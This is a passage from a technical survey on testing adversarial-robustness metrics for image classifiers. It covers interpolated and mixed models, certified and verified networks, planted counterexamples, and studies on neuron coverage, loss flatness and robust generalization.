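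OAT doesn't reach the lowest levels of robust accuracy, and the narrower range weakens correlations. In this table, OAT covers 32 percentage points of robust accuracy and the separate networks cover 55. If the levels are spread evenly across each range, a metric whose correlation with robust accuracy is 0.80 across the separate networks would have a correlation of about 0.61 across the OAT settings, by the range-restriction formula.

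SMART's noise causes a further difficulty, because randomness often leads to gradient masking.

### Interpolating between two sets of weights

If a standard and a robust network have the same architecture, an evaluator can average their weights one by one:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{standard}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{robust}}.$$

This is the standard network at α = 0 and the robust one at α = 1. Producing the networks in between takes no further training, but they may not work at all.

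A small example shows why. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. A second network has the same two hidden units in the opposite order, so it computes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is also x. The input and output weights are both (1, −1) in the first network and both (−1, 1) in the second. Halfway between these two sets of weights, every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks output x.

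Networks trained separately from random starting points have the same problem on a large scale, because nothing makes matching features end up in matching positions. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that interpolating between two such networks gives no better accuracy than guessing. The path is usually smooth when the networks share part of their training, such as when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

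They used this to study natural distribution shifts, not attacks. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and interpolated between the original and the fine-tuned weights:

| Weights | ImageNet | Average over five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Halfway | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The halfway network does better than the networks at either end of the path, both on ImageNet and on the shifted data. This is useful for someone who wants one strong model, but it means the levels can't be ranked by their position on the path.

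Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, applied interpolation to adversarial robustness. A model soup is a weighted sum of several networks' weights,

$$\theta^{w}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

To make the networks compatible, they began with one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned copies of it against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. On ImageNet they also fine-tuned a copy on clean images. Interpolating between this copy and the original gave the series of models an evaluator needs, with a smooth trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Training should start with the robust network, because a short adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network did not work well.

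Here too, robustness did not always peak at one of the two unmixed networks. In mixtures of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and its ℓ2 copy, ℓ∞ robustness was highest with 90% of the weight on the original. On ImageNet, the best soup had a weight above 1 on the original network and a negative weight on the copy.

Soups of networks trained against different norms could also test whether a metric tracks robustness to the intended threat model. Moving from the ℓ∞ network towards its ℓ1 copy lowers ℓ∞ robustness and raises ℓ1 robustness, so a metric of ℓ∞ robustness should fall. The robust accuracies in this study were mostly measured with 40-step PGD, so they too need checking with a stronger attack.

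Networks with no shared training can sometimes be joined by reordering one network's units to match the other's before looking for a path between them. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) found that this greatly reduced the loss of robustness along the path between two adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, instead trained a curved path between two separately trained networks to keep the loss on clean images low. Between a standard and a robust network, clean loss had no barrier, but the loss under attack peaked partway along the path, which an evaluator who checked only clean accuracy would have missed. Between two robust networks, the models on the path had clean losses similar to those at the ends but were less robust. Such models could be useful for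 testing a metric, because it could not rank them correctly just by following clean loss.

More recent work uses interpolation to improve a single model. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) averages the current weights with those from earlier epochs during adversarial training, to stop the decision boundary from changing too quickly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolates between checkpoints of a language model to improve its answers to mathematics problems. This suggests that language models with averaged weights can also work well, but it does not show that their resistance to attack would change smoothly.

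### Mixing the outputs

Two classifiers with different architectures have no matching weights to average, but an evaluator can still average their output probabilities. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, compute the mixed score of class i as

$$\log\left((1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\mathrm{standard}}(x)+\alpha\,p_i^{\mathrm{robust}}(x)\right).$$

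The logarithm puts the scores on the scale that common attacks are designed for. Giving these attacks raw probabilities can mask the gradient. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the predicted class.

In the worst case, an attack makes the standard classifier completely certain of a wrong class. Suppose the robust classifier, on the same image, still gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the wrong class 0.2. With α = 0.6, the correct class gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the wrong class gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the attack succeeds. With α = 0.7, the correct class gets 0.49 and the wrong class gets 0.44, so the attack fails.

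In general, the mixture keeps the robust classifier's decision if that classifier's lead over every other class stays at least (1 − α)/α for all permitted changes. In the example the lead is 0.5, so α must be at least 2/3. At α = 0.5 the lead must be 1, meaning complete certainty, and below 0.5 there is no guarantee. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the required lead, so the share of images with a guarantee never shrinks. Robust accuracy may be higher than this share, and an evaluator still has to measure it.

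The evaluator must assume that the attacker knows both classifiers and α. An evaluator who attacked only the robust classifier and then tested the altered images on the mixture could overestimate the mixture's robustness, because images that fool the robust classifier often don't fool the standard one. A real attacker would look for a change that fools the standard classifier completely and also reduces the robust classifier's lead.

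Knowing the design matters even more if α varies from image to image. Bai, Anderson and colleagues also trained a small network that chooses α for each input. An attacker can try to make this network choose an α that favors the standard classifier, and they added a component to AutoAttack for this attack. For a graded set of models, a fixed α is easier to test.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improved the mixture without any training by adjusting each classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100, the resulting mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust model and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy. Comparing these two models is a good test of whether a metric follows clean accuracy, since a metric of robustness should barely differ between them.

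MixedNUTS is also hard to measure with gradient-based metrics. It converts the standard classifier's output to a probability of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. Like Goodfellow's staircase, this output is flat except where it jumps from one predicted class to another, so a gradient taken through the mixture reflects only the robust classifier. The attacks in the study had to work around this, and a metric that doesn't may overestimate the mixture's robustness.

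### Twenty settings are not twenty models

Levels from one network are useful for testing metrics because they share an architecture, training data, a random seed and most or all of their weights, so few differences other than robustness can explain a change in the metric. Small gaps in robustness are also easier to measure. Suppose two settings have robust accuracies near 50% on 10,000 images, differ by 2 points, and disagree on 4% of the images. The standard error of the gap is 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 if their errors were unrelated.

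An evaluator who treats the settings of λ as independent models will greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose a metric has nothing to do with robustness but changes steadily as λ rises, as many properties of a network would. If robustness also rises steadily, the metric will rank 20 settings either perfectly or exactly backwards. The chance of a perfect ranking by luck is then about one in two, however many settings are tested, compared with less than one in a billion billion for 20 independent models.

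Zhao and colleagues' study has this weakness. They measured nine models on each path and found a high correlation between the loss under attack and a measure of how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. They also gave a theoretical reason for the link, under certain assumptions about the loss. Still, the nine models on a path count as roughly one observation. They averaged the correlation over thousands of test images, but this does not add any networks. The same problem applies to the 460 soups that Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues made from four networks.

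The evaluator should calculate one correlation for each independently trained network and treat each network as one observation. Training six separate networks at one seed takes about as much compute as 45 standard runs, which is also enough to train five adjustable networks with different seeds. A metric unrelated to robustness would have a 1 in 32 chance of correlating with it in the expected direction in all five.

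Training with different seeds does not remove side effects of the method, however. In OAT, the switch between batch normalisation layers could make a metric jump between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 in every network, even if robustness hardly changed. The evaluator can avoid the switch by training without λ = 0. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with a single set of batch normalisation layers, stayed within half a point of separately trained networks. A few separately trained models would then replace the fragile level lost by omitting λ = 0 and show whether the metric also works outside the adjustable networks.

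## Models whose robustness is known by proof or construction

Attacks are used to measure the robustness of models in adversarially trained and interpolated series, but they give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A metric is wrong if it rates a model as robust and an attack breaks it, but if every attack fails on a model the metric rates as fragile, the mistake could be in the metric or in the attacks. For example, the reported robust accuracy of one RobustBench classifier fell from 52.4% to 7.4% under stronger attacks. Before then, a metric that rated the classifier as fragile would have looked wrong.

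For some models, an evaluator can settle such disagreements, because either a proof guarantees a certain amount of robustness or the builder has planted a failure and knows where it is.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with a guarantee. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Let p_A be the probability that f chooses the most common class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to x with an ℓ2 length below R alters g's answer, where

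$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.919) is 1.4.

Classifier A from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, outputs 14 at (3, 2), which is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 from the decision boundary. Noise with σ = 2 gives the output a standard deviation of 2 × 5 = 10, so the output stays positive with probability Φ(1.4), or 0.919. With p_A = 0.919 and p_B = 0.081, the formula gives R = (2/2) × (1.4 + 1.4) = 2.8, which equals the true distance.

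Moving x also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The proof shows that the worst classifier with the given p_A is a linear one that makes all its errors on the side the cloud moves towards. With two classes, after x moves a distance d, this classifier is still correct on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the copies. That share falls to one half when d = R.

Other classifiers with the same p_A and certificate can be more robust. Suppose a classifier makes errors only beyond two boundaries, on opposite sides of x and each 3.49 away. With σ = 2 it also has p_A = 0.919 and a certificate of 2.8, but the smoothed classifier's answer changes only at a distance of about 3.5.

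Raising σ makes larger radii possible, but the added noise hides more of the image, which lowers p_A and clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on noisy images at several values of σ. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
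| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Classifiers with high σ have certificates at large radii, but at small radii they certify fewer images than classifiers with low σ, so robustness does not simply rise with σ.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the lower end of a confidence interval, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image. Across 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so the certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero however robust the classifier is.

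The certificates take a lot of compute. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a single GPU, or about 42 hours for the full test set. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and the researchers certified only 500.

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier beyond each image's certified radius R to see how far its true robustness might exceed the certificate. They found an adversarial perturbation within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. The experiment doesn't show whether the certificate is far too low for the other 47% or the attack was too weak.

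An evaluator must also compute the metric on the smoothed classifier, because the certificate does not cover the network f inside it. The guarantee is weak in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, so a classifier needs a certified ℓ2 radius of that size to guarantee robustness within that budget.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

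A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this property to calculate a lower bound on the size of harmful input changes.

Let M be a network's margin at x, the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. The shortest way to close this gap is to lower the correct class's score by M/2 and raise the rival's by M/2. The list of scores then moves a distance of √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. If the network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, a change δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the prediction stays the same whenever

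$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}.$$

With a margin of 2 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is about 1.41. For ℓ∞ changes, where L limits the movement of each score separately, the radius is M/(2L). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this in a version for general norms. L is a proven upper limit on the slope, unlike CLEVER's sampled estimate, so the computed radius can't exceed the true one.

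The certificate can easily be too low, because the usual way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input. Its first layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and its next layer does the reverse. The output equals the input, so the true L is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certificate is a quarter of what the true L would give. A network that passes on its input unchanged at every layer is equally robust, but its certificate is four times as large.

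As Cohen and colleagues note, such bounds are very loose for expressive networks. Designers usually avoid this by building every layer so that L = 1. *LiST* (2026), which proposes a training method for these networks, mentions two ways to do this: dividing a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer stretches any input, and making the layer preserve lengths. Training must also produce large margins. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, warns that if training ignores the margin, the certificates are correct but close to zero.

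The bound also gives little information about which of two certified networks is more robust. Suppose both have a guaranteed radius of 1 at some input. In the first, the margin shrinks at the maximum rate along the shortest path to a mistake, so the nearest mistake is at distance 1. In the second, the function is steepest elsewhere and the margin shrinks at a quarter of that rate around this input, so the nearest mistake is at distance 4.

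When L = 1 for every network, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so a margin metric will match the certificate perfectly, whatever the true robustness. The evaluator needs a different reference for that metric, such as a strong attack or an exact verifier.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier determines whether any permitted change to an input alters the model's prediction. If it finishes, it returns either a proof that no such change exists or an example of one. To find the distance to the nearest mistake, an evaluator runs the verifier at different budgets ε. A proof at ε = 0.010 and a counterexample at ε = 0.011 would place the distance between those two values.

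Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, each of which is either on or off. If every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so verifiers use branch and bound. They first calculate a guaranteed range for the outputs over all inputs within the budget. If this range is too wide to show whether the network is robust, they choose a unit, treat its "on" and "off" states as separate problems, and calculate tighter ranges for each.

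According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 no exact verification method worked beyond about 100,000 hidden units, and networks of that size needed special training. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three verifiers each solved all 186 problems about networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. On 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be provably robust (certified training), the best verifier solved 38.

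In the data behind those 60 problems, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks. The upper end of each range below assumes every undecided image is robust.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Proven robust | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
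| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so even this verifier can't establish which network in a pair is more robust. At 2/255 the standard network leads by almost 6 points in certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust by as much as 8.6 points. The verifier used about 400 hours of computing time on the undecided images for that wide network alone.

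These networks also differ from the ones most metrics are meant for. The two trained for 8/255 have a clean accuracy of about 57%, compared with 85% for the ResNet-18 that Sridhar and colleagues trained against PGD at the same budget.

Even a completed proof applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A counterexample very close to the decision boundary can therefore fool the network in one piece of software but not in another. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues used one fixed software version to check counterexamples, and did not penalise a tool if the network's outputs missed the required values by at most 0.0001.

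### The binarization test

A builder can also make a model that certainly isn't robust. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, used this idea to test whether an attack is strong enough for the defence it is meant to evaluate. For each test image, their binarization test does the following:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted budget around the image, and other random points on its edge.
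2. Run all the points through the defended network, leaving out its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and the network classifies it differently from the image. An attack that finds no adversarial examples is therefore too weak. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything that was hindering the attack should still be present.

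Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, requiring the attack in each to succeed on at least 95% of the images. Eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers then broke the other two.

In one of those two, the original attack succeeded on only 4% of the images, although each had at least one guaranteed adversarial example. The evaluation code let the batch normalisation layers update their statistics, so the model changed during the attack. After the researchers froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every image in the test. The robust accuracy of the defence itself fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

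Two flawed evaluations passed the test, and the paper counts them as false positives. In the first, the attack tried to move each image away from its predicted class instead of its true class, which sometimes corrected the prediction on images the model had already misclassified. The modified network classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted and true classes always match and the error has no effect in the test. In the second, the test was too easy, because random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

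Running a random search alongside the attack shows whether the test is too easy. If it is, the evaluator can make it harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points. For one defence, robust accuracy was 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% under three different attacks. As the researchers made the test harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer adversarial examples, while the strongest still succeeded on every image.

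An evaluator could use the same modified networks to test a metric. Every image has a mistake within ε, so a metric that gives a greater distance to the nearest mistake is wrong. But the planted points are random, so the true distance could be a small fraction of ε. The test would then miss an estimate that was several times too high but still below ε.

### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, but the organisers later found these results unsound. Such results are hard to check if no other tool finds a counterexample.

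For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with known counterexamples to robustness. Each network had 20 random inputs, ten of which had a counterexample planted near the edge of the perturbation budget. One part of the training loss pushed the network to misclassify the planted points, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made them easier for attacks to find. The other part was adversarial training, which removed mistakes elsewhere. To stop old mistakes from returning, it used adversarial inputs generated over up to 300 recent epochs.

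The researchers then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, which shows that a reference measurement based on strong attacks can be badly wrong. But such extreme cases may be rare in ordinary networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified one was less than 0.001, compared with budgets of 0.2 and 0.5.

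Three verifiers falsely certified inputs that had planted counterexamples. On one network, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine such inputs in one of its settings. Both tools used the same software library, which handled one type of pooling layer incorrectly, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug. The 2026 version also included problems that verifiers could prove. Ladner and colleagues marked eight answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect on the 2026 version. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark.

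Another benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, includes both networks known to be open to attack and networks known not to be. Its author generates logical formulas, half of which can be made true by some choice of true and false values, and converts each into a small network. The network produces a forbidden output for some permitted input exactly when the formula can be made true. The evaluator therefore knows that no attack can succeed on 50 of the 100 networks. Four verifiers got all 100 right, while one gave 14 incorrect answers.

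### What each construction can test

For a metric that estimates the distance to the nearest mistake, the constructions support different checks:

| Construction | Catching overestimates | Calibrating absolute values | Ordering models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Lipschitz bounds | No, but they catch estimates below the certified radius | Only where the bound is known to be exact, as for linear classifiers | Only if one model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack |
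| Exact verification | Yes | Yes, on small networks | Yes, if few images remain undecided |
| Binarization test, SoundnessBench | Yes, if the estimate exceeds ε | No | Only against a model with a proof of robustness on the same inputs |
| SAT ReLU | Yes, at one budget | No | Yes, between networks with and without a forbidden output |

A metric without units of distance, such as loss flatness, can't be too high or too low in this sense, so only the last column applies to it.

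Binarized copies would be practical to add to the five-level CIFAR-10 series because each needs only a new last layer, which takes little compute to train. If a metric gives the copies about the same scores as the 8/255 models they came from, the metric probably depends on something in the earlier layers that does not ensure robustness.

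## What graded image classifiers showed about robustness metrics

Between 2019 and 2025, researchers tested robustness metrics on sets of six to 1,344 image classifiers. The correlations they found are more informative if the networks had several distinct levels of robustness and the reference measurement could distinguish those levels.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the percentage of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from software testing, where a test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. One refinement divides the range of each unit's outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. Researchers hoped to make networks more robust by testing them on images that gave high coverage and retraining them on the failures.

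In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 25 metrics, eight of them coverage criteria, on 100 networks. They trained 14 architectures on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, then attacked each network with FGSM, JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels) and C&W (which searches for a small change that still causes an error). For each attack, they retrained a copy of the network on the original data plus the attacked images, giving 75 retrained networks and 25 originals.

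Networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with a Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the other reference, a global Lipschitz constant. Only one of the eight criteria correlated positively with CLEVER, weakly and only on CIFAR-10. Retraining with added attacked images that raised coverage was not associated with a higher CLEVER score either. Some correlations also depended on the architecture, and the GoogLeNet family often gave results opposite to those of the other families.

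Neither reference measures what happens under attack. A global Lipschitz constant computed by multiplying the constants of the separate layers can be far too high, and CLEVER relies on an estimate of the steepest slope near the input. To get that estimate, an evaluator samples batches of random points near the input, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution (a statistical distribution for maxima) to the recorded slopes. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimated maximum. If the steepest sampled slope is 4.8, for example, the fit might put the maximum at 5.

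The CLEVER team responded to Goodfellow's staircase example by ignoring the rounding step when computing gradients. This works only when a separate step masks the gradients. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as in catastrophic overfitting, which leaves no separate step to ignore. An evaluator who uses CLEVER as a reference therefore needs to check it with attacks, at least on the retrained networks.

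It is also unknown how much robustness varied across the 100 networks. Dong and colleagues retrained on a fixed collection of images that had fooled the original network, rather than using adversarial training. A retrained network could classify those images correctly and still be just as vulnerable to a new attack. If most of the networks were about equally fragile, that narrow range would weaken the correlation for any metric, good or bad. The study is good evidence that coverage does not correlate with CLEVER, but weaker evidence that it does not correlate with robustness.

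*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) later tested coverage more directly. The researchers trained YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, to find people in crowded scenes. They altered images, kept those that sharply lowered the detector's accuracy, and retrained the detector on them. In one version, they kept an altered image only if it also raised coverage. Retraining improved detection accuracy by 26% to 64% on average, depending on whether the test images had natural changes, corruptions or adversarial changes. The researchers found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

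Pavlitskaya and colleagues also describe two earlier results on ordinary classifiers. Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network misclassified. Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer test inputs when they took neuron coverage into account. These studies are stronger evidence against coverage than the 100 networks, because they compare coverage with failures rather than with another metric.

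### Flatness of the loss surface

Plotting a network's loss against its weights gives a surface. At a flat minimum of this surface, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The surface for test images differs a little from the one for training images, so the loss should rise less from training to test images at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, examined whether this holds for the loss under attack. Their average-case measure is the typical rise in that loss after a random disturbance ν of the weights w:

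$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\left(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),y\right)\right]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\left(f_{w}(x+\delta),y\right).$$

The measure is the average rise in the loss under attack over ten random disturbances to the model's weights. If the loss is 1.5 and the disturbances raise it to 1.9 on average, the measure is 0.4. Lower values mean a flatter loss surface. The disturbance to each layer can be up to half the size of that layer's weights. A worst-case version searches for the most harmful disturbance instead, within a much smaller limit.

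Scaling the disturbance to the weights matters because the same function can be written with larger or smaller weights. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network's weights without changing its predictions, another common measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the sharpest curvature in any direction), changed from 1,990 to 505 in one version and 7,936 in another. All three versions were equally robust, so a metric should have scored them the same. The measures Stutz and colleagues proposed did not depend on the scaling.

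The networks were mostly ResNet-18 models, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 150 epochs. They differed in training method (including TRADES and MART), activation function, weight decay, data augmentation and label noise, among other things. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 test images to measure the loss under attack, with 20-step PGD and ten restarts, and the error rate, with AutoAttack. Average-case flatness had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 and a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻²¹, which would require more than 70 networks at a correlation of 0.85. Worst-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of only 0.54 with that loss.

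These networks are a graded set, with references strong enough to rank them, but the 0.87 correlation is with loss, not robust accuracy. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Many of the networks had a higher loss than that. In that range, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less confident in its wrong answers, while the number of wrong answers hardly changes.

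The paper also lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack for 19 of the training methods. Across these 19, the Spearman correlation between average-case flatness and robust accuracy is 0.72, and worst-case flatness does equally well. The error rate on attacked training images takes much less work to measure and does slightly better, at 0.74. Networks that fit their training images less closely tend to be more robust on test images because they have overfitted less. Flatness correlates more strongly with this training error (0.87) than with robust accuracy. Controlling for training error, the partial correlation between flatness and robust accuracy is only 0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with 19 networks.

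So flatness may mostly reflect how far a network has overfitted. This fits Stutz and colleagues' explanation that strong regularisation (anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) leads to flatter minima and better robustness. But if flatness mostly reflects overfitting, it would be a poor guide to robustness when two networks have overfitted equally.

The range of robustness is narrow too. Robust accuracy runs from 37.2% to 51.1% across the 19 methods, and most of the differences come from overfitting late in training. When Stutz and colleagues stopped each run early, 18 of the 19 networks were between 42.2% and 47.0%. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is about 1.6 points. The researchers also tested public RobustBench models trained with early stopping and found them both flatter and more robust than their own networks, but the two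 groups also differ in many other ways, including architecture.

### 1,344 networks and the robust generalization gap

The largest study of this kind is by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | standard, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
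| Attack steps in training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | ordinary, or with adversarial changes to the weights |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | with or without |
| Extra data | with or without |
| Early stopping | with or without |

Standard training has no attack steps, so there are seven combinations of training method and step count. There are 1,344 networks in total, 192 of them with standard training. Under 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255, the most robust network classified about 65% of test images correctly.

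The researchers mainly tried to predict the robust generalization gap rather than this accuracy. The gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. A network can have a small gap without being robust. The first two rows below use results from Stutz and colleagues, and the third is a made-up network that fails on every attacked image.

| Network | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
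|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 5.7 points |
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 points |
| No robustness | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A metric that predicted the gap perfectly would rank the third network first.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with robust accuracy on test images as the target. They computed each measure on the training images, either unaltered or attacked with PGD. The table gives Kendall's τ over all the networks for some of the measures.

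| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Change in the prediction under attack | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Average-case flatness (higher is sharper) | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Size of the input gradient, unaltered images | −0.42 | −0.17 |
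| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |

A small gap and a high robust accuracy are both desirable, so when a measure has the same sign in both columns, a higher value is a good sign for one and a bad sign for the other. Networks with larger margins on attacked images have larger gaps, and the paper concludes that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. But those networks also tend to be more robust on test images.

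The strong correlation between margin and gap follows partly from how the two are defined. A network with large margins on attacked training images classifies most of them correctly, so its robust accuracy on training images is high. The gap is that accuracy minus robust accuracy on test images. Since no network exceeds 65% on test images, one with nearly 100% on training images must have a gap of at least about 35 points.

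The last two rows show that a metric's usefulness depends on whether the target is the gap or robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend the size of the input gradient as a consistent indicator of the gap, and it was the best one among networks with similar losses on attacked training images, but it correlates only weakly with robust accuracy. The path norm is computed by squaring every weight and adding up the network's outputs for an input of all ones. It reaches a τ of 0.63 with the gap among networks that have a low loss on attacked training images, but over all the networks it is unrelated to robust accuracy.

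The smoothness results are closer to what the theory predicts. Networks whose outputs change less under attack have higher robust accuracy, with τ between −0.40 and −0.45. But these measures use PGD to find the change, so they require an attack, as the reference does.

Kim and colleagues describe flatness as a poor indicator, while Stutz and colleagues report a strong relationship. They disagree partly because they use different targets. Kim and colleagues included the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, and its Kendall's τ of −0.42 with robust accuracy means that flatter networks tend to be more robust. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than other correlations for the same data. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, 0.42 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.61, which is still well below 0.85 but in the same direction.

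### What changed when one setting was fixed

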